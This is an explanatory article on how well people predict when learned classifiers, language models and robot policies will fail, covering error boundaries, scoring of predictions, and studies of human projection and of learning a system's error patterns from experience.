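# How well people predict when learned AI and robot policies will fail

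## What it means to predict a learned system's failure

An operator who supervises a robot must repeatedly decide whether to leave it running. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, built a system that lets operators step in before an error instead of after it. The operator wears a headset that projects the robot arm's next second and a half of planned motion into the room. Suppose the arm must set a pot on a stove, put a carrot into the pot and close the lid. If the projected path heads for the pot before the gripper has picked up the carrot, the operator can squeeze a trigger and steer the arm by hand. Most comparable systems offer no preview, so their operators must anticipate the error from what they know of the machine or wait until it happens.

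A failure prediction is a person's judgement, made before the outcome, that a system will fail in a given case. It is useful because it gives people time to intervene. A doctor can reject an AI's bad recommendation, and an operator can stop a robot arm before it knocks over a pot.

A learned system follows rules that a program extracted from data or from trial and error. The simplest kind is a classifier, which assigns a case, such as a patient's record, to a category, such as "likely to return to hospital within thirty days". A policy maps what a robot or software agent observes to what it does next. Engineers can produce a learned policy by having a program imitate recorded human demonstrations, as Jiang and colleagues did, or by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. Some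 learned policies are very broad. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot foundation model as a general-purpose model that lets a robot attempt a wide range of tasks on request, and users will inevitably request some that were not in its training.

### Mental models and error boundaries

A learned policy comes with no list of the situations in which it fails, so its supervisor relies on a mental model, a working idea of how the system behaves. According to *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), people form this model from initial instruction and refine it through experience. A mental model can cover how the system works or when it errs, and a person can understand one well and the other poorly.

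Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave a formal definition of what a person must know to tell when a system errs. Take a classifier *h* that receives an input *x* and outputs a recommended action *h(x)*. Its error boundary is the function

f : (x, h(x)) → {true, false}

which returns "true" where the recommendation is correct and "false" where it is not. The person's mental model of that boundary is

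m : x′ → {true, false}

where "true" means that the person trusts the system with the case, and x′ contains only the features that the person can see. If *m* returns "true" where *f* returns "false", the person accepts a wrong recommendation. In the opposite case the person throws away a good one.

The prime on x′ indicates that the person and the system may have different information about the same case. A doctor may know that a patient skips medication, which the electronic record omits, while the classifier may use recent test results that the doctor has not seen. Two patients can then look identical to the doctor although the classifier is right about one and wrong about the other. Bansal and colleagues call this a representation mismatch, and it is one reason an error boundary can look random to the person trying to learn it. In their example, a classifier errs for 90% of young patients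 with low blood pressure. A doctor who has learned this pattern perfectly and distrusts the classifier for every such patient will still be wrong about the remaining 10%. An imperfect score need not indicate a poor mental model, because the observer may lack the information needed to predict some failures.

The error boundary is easy to confuse with the decision boundary, which separates inputs that receive different outputs. A readmission classifier's decision boundary separates the patients it flags from those it doesn't, while its error boundary runs through both groups because it misclassifies some patients in each.

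For a robot, the definition's *x* becomes a situation and *h(x)* a stretch of motion. Judging whether the motion is correct requires a standard from outside the policy, such as whether the carrot ends up in the pot. The judgment can also depend on whether it covers a single motion or the whole task, because a robot may recover from one bad motion, or fail a long task through a series of motions none of which looked wrong at the time.

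### The right answer, the output and the error

In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) reviewed 32 papers that tested how well people understand machine learning models, and sorted the papers' measures by what the person had to understand. Each input has a correct answer Y, a model output Ŷ, and an error Z, which is 1 when Y and Ŷ differ and 0 when they agree. Chen and colleagues call the mapping from inputs to correct answers the task decision boundary, and the mapping from inputs to model outputs the model decision boundary. If the two boundaries are drawn as lines on a plane of inputs, the model's errors lie between them.

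Researchers use different experiments to test how well people know the correct answer, predict the model's output, and recognize its errors. They test the first by having people decide cases with the model's help. They test the second by asking people what the model will do with a new input, which is called action prediction when the system is a robot or an agent. They test the third by checking whether people follow the model when it is right and reject its answer when it is wrong.

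Z depends on both Y and Ŷ, so someone who knows the output also needs some idea of the right answer to tell whether the output is wrong. Chen and colleagues separate tasks in which people already know the answer, such as recognising an object in a picture, from tasks in which they do not, such as judging whether a defendant will reoffend. People can spot an object-recognition mistake as soon as they see the output, but seeing a prediction about a defendant does not tell them whether it is right. Chen and colleagues imagine an alien who reads no human language but learns that the word "basketball" leads a classifier to label a text as sports. The alien could become rather good at predicting the classifier's labels but would never notice a wrong one.

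They also prove, more generally, that an explanation computed from the model alone can help a person understand the model's outputs, but can help them understand its errors only if they already know something about the task. The proof concerns single cases and assumes that the output is already the best answer the model can give. Developers who debug a model usually have this knowledge, which may be why explanations help them.

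Robot supervision falls somewhere in between. Anyone can see that a gripper moving to the pot without the carrot has gone wrong, but it is much harder to tell whether a slightly off-centre grasp will hold, even when the whole motion is visible.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports evidence of the same gap in people. In its experiment, 1,250 people estimated New York apartment prices, most of them with the help of a simple statistical model. The model used either two or eight features of the apartment, and its arithmetic was either visible or hidden. People who saw the two-feature model's arithmetic were best at predicting its prices. Participants then saw an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high because it added $350,000 per bathroom. People who could see the arithmetic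 corrected this price less than people who could not. A repeat of the experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave the same result.

The effect of transparency varied with the experiment's design. In a third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, and those shown its arithmetic corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments had. In a fourth, a note pointing out the odd apartments nearly eliminated the difference between participants who could see the arithmetic and those who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the detail had distracted people from the strange floor plan. They tested whether people had spotted a mistake indirectly, by measuring how far people's estimates moved away from the model's price. They also asked people, after showing them the price, how confident they were that the model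 had got it right, but did not base the test on those answers. Still, the people best able to predict the model's output had no advantage in spotting the mistake.

Predicting a system's actions is an imperfect test of whether someone understands it. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski et al. (2026) found that participants whose mental model fully matched an algorithm's objective predicted its behaviour with 97.5% accuracy. But only 133 of 1,250 participants had a full or high match, and 8% of participants predicted at least 80% of the behaviour correctly with little or no match.

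A person can also predict a failure without predicting the action. Sheidlower and colleagues give the example of a robot placing a vase on a shelf. A user who knows the robot sometimes drops the vase can be ready to catch it without knowing what path the arm will take.

### Scoring the predictions

Accuracy, the share of predictions that turn out right, is often misleading unless it is compared with the base rate, the overall frequency of failure. Across the 16 robot tasks that Sheidlower and colleagues used, the mean success rate was about 66%, so a person who always predicted success would be right about two-thirds of the time without knowing anything about any particular task. Accuracy is more misleading when failures are rarer. If 50 of 1,000 runs fail, a supervisor who always predicts success is 95% accurate but identifies none of the failures.

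| | Never expects failure | Flags 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught | 0 | 30 |
| Failures missed | 50 | 20 |
| False alarms | 0 | 70 |
| Successes left alone | 950 | 880 |
| Predictions that are right | 95% | 91% |

The supervisor who never predicts failure is more accurate overall than the one who flags 100 runs, but catches none of the 50 failures. The one who flags 100 runs catches 30 of them (60%), while flagging 100 runs at random would catch about five. The other 70 flags are false alarms.

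Whether flagging is worth the needless interventions depends on the stakes. If every alarm on a failing run prevents the failure, flagging is worthwhile when one failure does more harm than 70/30, or about 2.3, needless interventions. Bansal and colleagues used a game to study whether people can learn an error boundary from experience. The game paid players 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation, took away 16 cents for accepting a wrong one and gave nothing for declining. On those terms, over the 1,000 runs, the supervisor who never expects failure would earn $30, the one who flags would earn $32, and one with perfect foresight would earn $38.

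Real people have reached nearly the same accuracy with much less useful predictions. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) reports on players of Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, who judged whether messages from other players were lies. They judged 91.4% of messages correctly, but would have been right about 94.9% if they had trusted every message. Acting on their suspicions would be worthwhile only if believing a lie were more than six times as harmful as making a false accusation. The same arithmetic applies to predicting machine failures, so comparing 91% with 95% accuracy reveals little without counts of the failures caught and the false alarms.

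Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for the task of picking out a faint signal from noise, keeps those counts separate. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies it to human oversight, where the supervisor looks for cues of trouble that may be absent, late or hard to notice. A standard summary of the hit and false-alarm rates is d′, which equals z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The supervisor who flags 100 runs has a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 7.4% (70 of 950), which gives a d′ of about 1.7. Random flagging gives zero. For the supervisor who never flags, d′ can't be calculated without a statistical correction, because there are no alarms from which to judge their ability. Papers also define "hit" differently. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a hit means accepting correct advice after first disagreeing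 with it, so a high hit rate reflects well-placed trust. Accepting wrong advice counts as a false alarm.

Calibration is how closely people's confidence matches the actual success rate. If a person is well calibrated, about 90% of the runs they give a 90% chance of success will succeed. To compute the expected calibration error, researchers group judgements by stated confidence, take the gap between confidence and actual success rate in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that this error was much larger for people's confidence in language models' answers than for the models' own confidence. On multiple-choice questions, people were mostly too confident that the answers were right.

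A well-calibrated supervisor may still be unable to tell which runs will fail. Someone who gives each of the 1,000 runs a 95% chance of success beforehand is perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts don't separate the failures from the successes. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) draws the same distinction between calibration and discrimination for language models' confidence in their own answers. In its example of weak discrimination, a model would have to withhold more than half of its correct answers to reduce its error rate from 25% to 5%.

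### Takeover and surprise

A supervisor's choice to take control is what ultimately matters. Dorsch and Moll (2024), in *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems*, describe good reliance as following a system when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. They call this trust calibration, although it concerns what people do rather than how sure they feel. Good reliance also depends on whether the person can do better than the system. Dorsch and Moll discuss an income-prediction study in which people struggled with the same cases as the model, and showing them the model's confidence did not make their decisions significantly more accurate. An operator who can steer a robot arm by hand is usually in a better position than the people in that study.

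A takeover occurs when a person takes control from a running automated system. Jiang and colleagues call it reactive when the operator relies only on what the robot is visibly doing, and proactive when the operator acts on a preview of an error still to come. A reactive takeover can still come in time if the operator reads the motion well. In some systems, software decides when the person takes over. The software in *AutoIntervene* (2026) scores the actions that the policy proposes, uses those scores to decide when to give the operator control, and returns control to the policy once its proposals are acceptable again. The number of takeovers in that system therefore reflects the software's criteria rather than the operator's foresight.

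Takeovers also make predictions hard to score. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that an intervention can hide the policy's failure. An operator who takes control while a robot washes a cup may have prevented a drop or may have stepped in unnecessarily. We can count the 70 false alarms in the worked example only because the example specifies how every run would have ended. In live supervision, a false alarm and a rescue can look the same. Jiang and colleagues' system helps by continuing to record what the policy would have done next while the operator steers, but these proposed motions don't show whether the task would have succeeded. Experimenters can avoid the problem by letting the run finish or by using recordings whose endings they already know.

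When prediction fails, the result may be an automation surprise, in which the automation does something its supervisor did not expect or does not do something the supervisor expected. The term comes from aviation. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, use it for cases where the autoflight system surprises a flight crew. Landman (2017) distinguishes surprise, a mismatch between new information and expectations, from startle, a bodily reaction to something sudden or threatening. A failure is not a surprise if the operator expected it, as when the operator correctly predicts that the arm will drop the vase. A robot may also surprise people when it succeeds, if it reaches the right result by an odd route.

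In a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots, de Boer and Hurts, in *Automation surprise*, found about three automation surprises per pilot per year, rarely with serious consequences. Woods and Sarter put the risk of a surprise highest where automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the user's mental model has gaps, and the system gives weak feedback about what it will do. Cockpit automation of that period ran on rules written by engineers, but a learned policy can meet all of these conditions. Crews usually noticed their misjudgement from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays. They noticed it when the aircraft failed to level off at its target altitude or to start its descent on time, and by then there might be too little time to recover.

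## What people expect before they have seen the system fail

*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* distinguishes the mental models people have of a system before they use it from those they develop through use, and attributes the early ones mostly to prior beliefs. Some of those beliefs are about machines in general, but many come from a lifetime of judging other people. For example, a teacher who has seen a pupil solve an equation need not test the pupil's addition, because someone who can solve equations can almost certainly add.

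In *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI*, Mueller (2020) uses "cognitive anthropomorphism" to mean the expectation that an AI's intelligence has the same nature as a person's. Mueller's examples come from the image classifiers of the time. People recognise a dog in a line drawing, at an odd angle or against an unusual background, but the classifiers did worse on such images. Many classifiers had also learned 1,000 categories that included more than 100 breeds of dog but no general category for "dog". When shown an unfamiliar dog, such a classifier would name a breed, perhaps "Chesapeake Bay Retriever". A person who named the breed would probably know dogs well, but the classifier did so because it had no more general answer available.

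Mueller also cites an argument by Bos and colleagues that thinking of an AI as human-like can be an effective way to start building a mental model of it. The assumptions in this habit that matter most for predicting failures are that what is hard for a person is hard for the machine, and that skill at one task implies skill at another.

### One ability or several

People also tend to start out optimistic. *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring* reports a representative German survey in which most respondents underestimated how often algorithms err when scoring borrowers or predicting reoffending. Those who underestimated the errors tended to be better educated.

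*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) compared people's expectations of AI with their expectations of other people. In January 2023, 203 online workers answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of another agent, either an "AI system" or a person who had taken the quiz earlier. The AI systems were versions of UnifiedQA and GPT-3, language models that are now several generations old. The researchers chose them to match the human agents' accuracy on each topic. In the high-accuracy group, for example, the AI answered 70.8% of the questions on cities correctly and the people 71.3%.

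A third of the participants never learned how anyone had scored. On average, they estimated another person's score, out of 12, at 0.8 points above their own and an AI's at 3.0 points above their own. The rest saw the true scores after every set. They adjusted their estimates within four to six sets and more slowly after that, but at the end they still rated the high-accuracy AI agents about 0.6 points above equally accurate people. Favouring the AI was a mistake here only because the researchers had matched the AI and human agents for accuracy. The same optimism might be justified for a much better language model.

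Participants' beliefs about the pattern of the agents' abilities matter more for predicting failures. To study them, Kelly and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing that explains scores by the ability of the test-taker and the difficulty of the test. A participant's estimate of the other agent's score on a set of questions is

x = f(a − d)

where *a* is the ability that the participant attributes to the agent and *d* is how hard the participant thinks the set is for that agent. The function *f* first turns the difference into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−(a − d)), and then, with some random noise, into a score from 0 to 12. If ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50% and the score is around 6. If ability is one unit higher, the probability is 73% and the score is around 9. The researchers observed only the estimated scores and worked backwards to the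 abilities and difficulties that best explained them.

Kelly and colleagues fitted two versions of a model to participants' estimates, one with a single ability per agent and one with a separate ability for each of the four topics. The four-ability version better predicted held-back estimates for both AI agents and people, so participants noticed that an agent could be better at one topic than another. But they expected an AI's abilities to be much more strongly correlated than a person's, even after seeing scores, although the true correlations were similar. Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias.

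Participants showed this bias when they judged the low-accuracy AI agents, which correctly answered 62.5% of the mathematics questions and 52.1% of the video-game questions, but only 31.3% of those on cities and 29.2% of those on art. After seeing a first round of scores, participants lowered their estimates on all four topics, even though their initial estimates for mathematics and video games were already too low. In the last round, their estimates for each topic were still too close to the overall average. A supervisor who judged an agent this way would reject too many of its mathematics answers and accept too many of its answers about art.

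Kelly and colleagues also compared two models of how participants estimated the performance of AI agents. In one, participants applied their own sense of which sets were hard and changed only the ability. In the other, they gave the agent difficulties of its own. The shared-difficulty model predicted estimates slightly better among participants who had seen no scores (an average log-likelihood of −1.72 against −1.77, where higher is better) and slightly worse among those who had (−2.18 against −2.13). The differences are small, but they fit the idea that people begin with their own sense of difficulty and partly abandon it as they see evidence. When participants thought they had done badly on a set, they lowered their estimate for another person more than for an AI.

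### Hard for people, hard for the machine

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested directly whether people carry human difficulty over to machines, a habit they call human projection. In their model, a task's perceived difficulty for an AI is

perceived difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × true AI difficulty

where λ is the degree of projection, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

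The tasks were 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. A problem's human difficulty was the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% of the problems correctly and failed roughly a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty.

In December 2023, 911 people estimated the chance that ChatGPT had answered particular problems correctly. Their average estimate, 80%, was almost exactly right, but they overestimated ChatGPT on easy problems, giving about 90% for the easiest, and underestimated it on hard ones, giving about 65% for the hardest. Their estimates fell by about 3 points for each ten-point rise in a problem's difficulty for humans. Among 222 others who predicted a randomly chosen person's answers, estimates fell by more than 6 points. Part of that difference seems to reflect general optimism about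 machines rather than a weaker tendency to assume that what is hard for humans is hard for ChatGPT, because the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about humans lowered their estimates at nearly the same rate as those who judged ChatGPT.

A good average estimate was little help in finding the errors. Suppose a supervisor has time to check half of the 414 answers and picks the half to the questions people find harder. ChatGPT made about 75 errors, spread about evenly across difficulty levels, so the supervisor would catch around 37, the same as by checking a random half. It was still reasonable to assume that ChatGPT would make more errors on questions people find harder. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people with little information about an AI fall back on what they know about humans, and this would have worked for a system with a more human pattern of errors.

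Projection also affects what people conclude from a single answer. Solving a problem that most of the class fails is stronger evidence of a pupil's ability than solving one that everyone can do. Failure is more informative when the problem is easy. Dreyfuss and Raux showed participants one of ChatGPT's answers, told them whether it was right, and asked again how confident they were about its performance on a different, hard problem. After a success, confidence rose by an extra 1.6 points for every ten points of human difficulty in the problem ChatGPT had solved. After a failure, confidence fell by 0.8 points less for every ten points of difficulty in the problem it had failed.

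Errors that no sensible person would make can therefore drive users away from a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux ran a field experiment with Dewey, a parenting-advice chatbot whose answers were mostly highly useful. They showed 905 current and expecting parents real answers in which Dewey had misunderstood the question. Raters had found these answers equally useless, but a person would be more likely to make some of the mistakes than others. Someone who is asked which car seat to buy might explain where to install one, but would be unlikely to recommend a brand of baby food. Of the parents who saw the less humanlike mistakes, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more humanlike ones.

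### How a hard success misleads

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, describe cases in which seeing a language model succeed led people to expect too much of it. In one, people saw a correct answer to an economics question about how much of any extra income a household spends. They became more confident that the same model would solve a calculation that only required adding, subtracting and multiplying small whole numbers. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, answered the economics question correctly but got the calculation wrong.

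Invented numbers can show how a careful observer might arrive at this mistake. Suppose the observer thinks that a system is equally likely to be strong or weak at quantitative questions, and assumes the success rates that would be plausible for people:

| | Strong system | Weak system |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the hard economics question | 60% | 10% |
| Solves the easy calculation | 95% | 70% |

Before seeing any answer, the observer gives the system an 82.5% chance of solving the calculation, the average of 95% for a strong system and 70% for a weak one. When the system gets the economics question right, the chance that it is strong rises from 50% to 0.60/(0.60 + 0.10), or 86%. The observer's confidence in the calculation then rises to 0.86 × 95% + 0.14 × 70%, or about 91%. If the system had solved another easy calculation instead, confidence would have risen only to 84%.

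The observer's reasoning is sound, but the table is wrong for this system. Suppose the system solves 60% of such calculations, and its skill at economics is unrelated to how well it does them. The observer was 22 points too confident before seeing the economics answer and 31 points too confident afterward. If the observer accepts any output that seems at least 90% likely to be right, the economics answer leads them to accept these calculations, 40% of which will be wrong.

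Vafa and colleagues studied how people use a model's answer to one question to predict whether it will answer another correctly. Their "human generalization function", b(x | x′, f), gives a person's belief that model *f* will answer question *x* correctly after the person has seen its answer to question x′. They collected 18,972 examples with questions from 79 tasks. Respondents estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would get one question right, saw a model's answer to another question, and could then revise their estimate.

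For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the system's answer to one did not change people's expectations about the other. The researchers trained a small language model to predict when it would. The model predicted that a wrong answer in chemistry would likely change expectations about a question on metabolism, but that a correct answer about a television sitcom would not change expectations about arithmetic. It also predicted changes more often after wrong answers (46%) than after right ones (32%).

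These findings seem to conflict with the general-intelligence bias that Kelly and colleagues found, but the experiments asked for different judgements. The trivia players rated one agent repeatedly on whole sets of questions, while the respondents of Vafa and colleagues saw a single answer. Dreyfuss and Raux add that people may see ability in mathematics as more closely related to ability in physics than to ability in literature. If so, people who see a system do well at one task expect it to do well at the next when the two tasks look related to a human.

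Such inferences can make a better model perform worse in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that can do all arithmetic. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, so it is at least as good as the first on every question. A user who recognises that the first model can do only arithmetic will give it only arithmetic and get no errors. If the user assumes that the second can do all mathematics and gives it equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus questions, a third of its answers will be wrong.

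Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight language models, using a score that penalises misplaced confidence more heavily as the stakes rise. GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569 out of 1, for a user who relies on a model whenever success seems more likely than not. It had the worst score, 0.379, for a user who demands 99% confidence, while Alpaca 7B, a much smaller model, scored 0.392. That gap is narrow, and the researchers took people's expectations from their trained predictor rather than from actual decisions to use a model. The result is weak evidence that small models are safer, but it suggests that a more capable model's failures are not necessarily easier to anticipate.

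Dreyfuss and Raux had 117 participants repeatedly delegate mathematics problems to a human or an AI and learn whether their choice had succeeded. Humans correctly answered 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI correctly answered 66% of each, so the best strategy was to use the AI only for hard problems. After 60 decisions, 34% of the participants who had worked with a named, human-like AI chose it for both kinds of problem, compared with 15% of those who had worked with the same AI presented as a "black box".

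### When human difficulty is a fair guide

How hard people find a question often helps predict whether a machine will get it wrong. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) studied several families of language models and found that questions that are easy for people are also easier for the models. But no range of questions was easy enough that users could rely on the larger and more heavily tuned models' answers without checking them. In a supplement, they list dozens of similar failures in models from 2024, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples are anecdotal, so they show that the problem persisted but not how common it was.

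*The Shared Word* (2026) grouped Dutch word puzzles by how many of three human judgements were correct. The language model Aya Expanse 32B solved 17.8% of the puzzles where all three judgements were wrong and 46.8% of those where all three were right. It did better on the puzzles that people found easier, but still failed more than half of the easiest ones. The much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles where all three judgements were wrong, so anyone who expected it to fail on those would usually have been mistaken.

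*Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that the word puzzles that are hard for people partly overlap with those that are hard for models. Difficulty matched more closely between models than between any model and people, although the paper measured the two kinds of match at different levels of detail. If the pattern is real, experience with one language model may help people predict another's failures better than knowing what people find hard.

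Human ratings worked better in *SciPredict* (2026), where language models had to predict the results of experiments in the natural sciences. The models were more accurate on predictions that people rated as easier or more feasible. The models' own confidence ratings did not separate their right answers from their wrong ones.

All these comparisons are within one kind of task, where human difficulty is most useful as a rough ranking. Across different kinds, tasks that are harder for people can be easier for machines. *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* notes that people find it much harder to multiply two six-digit numbers than to recognise a friend in a photograph, while computers are thousands of times faster and better than people at arithmetic. Researchers call this reversal Moravec's paradox. *A Quantum Probability Approach to Improving Human–AI Decision Making* gives stacking coloured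 blocks as an example of a physical task that people find simple and machines have struggled with. People who judge a robot's chances by how easy the job looks can therefore overestimate them.

People also cannot use their own sense of difficulty to predict which of two similar questions a model will get wrong. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes areas of competence and areas of high error that users cannot locate beforehand, and notes that a small change of wording can turn a right answer into a wrong one. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, Llama-2 70B correctly tracked the changing positions of players on a soccer team in one question but failed on an almost identical one, although a person who can follow one can follow the other.

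Recent evidence on whether people still hold the assumption is scarcer. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) compared how people reacted to an AI tool's errors on easy and hard tasks. The difficulty of the failed tasks did not significantly change how much participants would pay to use the tool, but it did affect how well they expected the tool to perform. In an exploratory analysis, the effect of difficulty appeared mainly among participants who rarely consume AI-related content. People who follow AI more closely may already have learned to expect odd failures, though an exploratory result cannot establish that.

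## Learning from experience where a system errs

People who begin with wrong assumptions about a system can correct some of them by using it. In a study by Kelly and colleagues, trivia players adjusted their estimates of an AI's scores within a few rounds. But a total score shows only how often a system fails, and a supervisor also needs to know which cases it fails on. To learn that from experience, the supervisor has to work out what the failures have in common.

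### The assembly-line game

Bansal and colleagues set their game on an assembly line. In each round an object appears, such as a small red circle, and the player decides whether it is defective. An AI system named Marvin recommends an answer. The player can accept the recommendation, which earns 4 cents if Marvin is right and costs 16 cents if Marvin is wrong, or press a "compute" button, which gives the right answer but earns nothing. Players get feedback and their reward after every choice.

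The researchers decided at random which objects counted as defective, so players could not learn to do the inspection themselves. Players could earn a high score only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong. The game therefore tests knowledge of the error boundary independently of task knowledge.

The payoffs determine how sure a player should be before accepting. If Marvin has a probability *p* of being right about an object, accepting it earns on average

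4p − 16(1 − p) = 20p − 16 cents

while computing earns nothing. Accepting is worthwhile only if 20p is greater than 16, which means that Marvin must be more than 80% likely to be right. The threshold rises with the cost of an error. If a wrong acceptance cost 36 cents, Marvin would have to be more than 90% likely to be right.

With these payoffs, a system that is right 80% of the time is worth nothing to a player who can't tell when it is wrong. Over 100 rounds, a player who accepted every recommendation would gain $3.20 from the 80 correct ones and lose $3.20 on the 20 wrong ones. A player who knew which 20 to refuse would keep the $3.20.

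Bansal and colleagues hired 25 online workers for each version of the game and discarded the lowest-scoring quarter, leaving about 19. They did this to exclude people who weren't trying, but they probably also excluded some who tried and failed to learn. The results therefore reflect what the better players learned more than what a typical newcomer would learn.

To measure progress, the researchers compared players' earnings with those of an ideal player who knew Marvin's error boundary from the start. The average gap shrank as the game went on, and Bansal (2021) reports in *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making* that it fell to zero for most players. Early in the game, the gap was largest in rounds where Marvin erred, because accepting a wrong answer cost 16 cents, while pressing "compute" unnecessarily gave up only 4.

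### How one worker learned about small circles

Bansal and colleagues traced one worker's choices through the game. The objects she saw had three visible features, and Marvin erred on all small circles and nothing else. Early on, she accepted Marvin's answer about a small red circle and lost 16 cents. She then started rejecting Marvin's answers about small red circles but kept accepting those about small blue ones, and lost money on several. Eventually she rejected those too, but then accepted an answer about another small red circle and lost again. After that, she rejected Marvin's answers about all small circles. She made most of her mistakes before round 45, in the first half of the game.

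The researchers inferred her reasoning from her choices. Someone who had memorised "small red circles" and "small blue circles" as two separate problems would make the same choices as someone who had concluded that colour was irrelevant. Her late mistake on a small red circle suggests that for a while she had a separate rule for each colour.

She could in principle have learned much faster. If she had known that Marvin's errors depended on a combination of two features, two failures would have been enough. The first failure, on a small red circle, would have left three possibilities: small red objects, small circles or red circles. The first failure on a small blue circle would then have ruled out the two that included red. But she did not know what form the rule took, and she had to remember earlier objects while new ones kept arriving.

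Her early rule was too narrow, because she blamed small red circles when all small circles were the problem. A player can also settle on a rule that is too broad and refuse every small object. A narrow rule costs 16 cents each time the player accepts an error it misses, while a broad rule costs only 4 cents each time the player refuses a good recommendation. So after one unexplained failure, a player would do well to refuse similar objects until there is good evidence that they are safe.

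### Which errors are easier to learn

Bansal and colleagues varied three properties of the game to find out what made Marvin's errors easier to learn. The first was parsimony, or how briefly one can describe where the system errs. Players earned more when Marvin erred on a single combination of features, such as red squares, than when it erred on two, such as red squares and small circles. Some features may be easier to notice than others, so the researchers gave different players equivalent rules with different features, such as blue circles instead of red squares.

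When Marvin erred on a single combination of features, players generally earned more if that combination involved more features, even though it took longer to describe. Bansal and colleagues attribute the higher earnings to the combination being more specific. "Small red circles", for example, is a longer description than "circles" but picks out a narrower group. The number of separate groups of errors may therefore matter more than the length of the description. Earnings are an imperfect measure of understanding, however, since they depend on how much money a player's misunderstandings cost as well as on how many there are.

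The second property was the number of visible features, and players generally earned less when there were more of them. The small-circle example helps to explain why. If the errors depend on two features, a single failure leaves three possible pairs when the objects have three features and 45 when they have ten. The player needs to see more failures to narrow down 45 pairs, and each failure costs money.

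The third property was stochasticity, or how random the errors are given the features the player can see. In the simplest version, Marvin always erred on objects that fitted the rule and never on others. The researchers compared this with three less predictable versions. The last two columns of the table show what a player would gain or lose on average by accepting Marvin's recommendation.

| Error rate on objects that fit the rule | Error rate on other objects | Accepting an object that fits | Accepting another object |
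|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −16 cents | +4 cents |
| 85% | 0% | −13 cents | +4 cents |
| 70% | 0% | −10 cents | +4 cents |
| 85% | 15% | −13 cents | +1 cent |

In all four versions, the best strategy is to refuse objects that fit the rule and accept the rest. When Marvin never erred outside the rule, the share of players making the best choice rose over time to 100%. When Marvin also erred on 15% of the other objects, the share barely improved and stayed close to half.

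The payoffs may account for part of that failure. On objects outside the rule, Marvin was right 85% of the time, just above the 80% at which accepting starts to pay. By a rough calculation, a player would need to see about 200 such objects to be reasonably sure that Marvin's accuracy was above the threshold. Players also had little reason to find out, because refusing cost them an average of only 1 cent per object. Some of the players who kept refusing may have understood fairly well where Marvin was weak and decided that the other objects were not worth the risk.

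Random errors also made players more reluctant to trust Marvin when it erred only on objects that fitted the rule. In the version with a 70% error rate on those objects, Bansal and colleagues point to rounds where Marvin was right but fewer than half of the players accepted its answer. Refusing could still have been sensible, because Marvin had only a 30% chance of being right about an object that fitted the rule.

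Real systems are likely to make some errors that look random to their users. The user and the system may have different information, the developer may have chosen a simpler model that gets a few borderline cases wrong, or the outcome itself may be partly unpredictable. Bansal and colleagues advise developers choosing between two equally accurate models to pick the one whose errors are less random, and say that even a slightly less accurate model can be better if people can more easily tell when to overrule it. They also suggest showing users a running record of the errors seen so far, which might help them cope with a more complicated error boundary, but they did not test this.

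The game supports this advice only in a general way, because Bansal and colleagues report most comparisons as charts, without statistical tests, and each version had few players. The contrast between errors that occurred only when the rule applied and errors that also occurred when it didn't is large enough to take seriously, but the smaller differences could partly reflect chance.

### When the cases are photographs

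Bos and colleagues (2019) had people predict the performance of an image classifier. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), who continued that work in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, report that people in the 2019 study did not learn to predict the classifier's performance over several trials and tended to assume that it processed pictures much as they did.

The 2022 experiment gave people more practice. Glasgow and colleagues showed 149 online workers three sets of 20 photographs and asked them to predict whether a classifier would label each one as related to baseball. Half of the photographs in each set were about baseball, and most of the rest showed other sports. The classifier was more than 90% accurate in general, but the researchers selected photographs so that it would err on six in each set, missing three baseball pictures and labelling three others as baseball. For each photograph,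 participants gave their own answer, predicted the classifier's, and then saw its actual answer.

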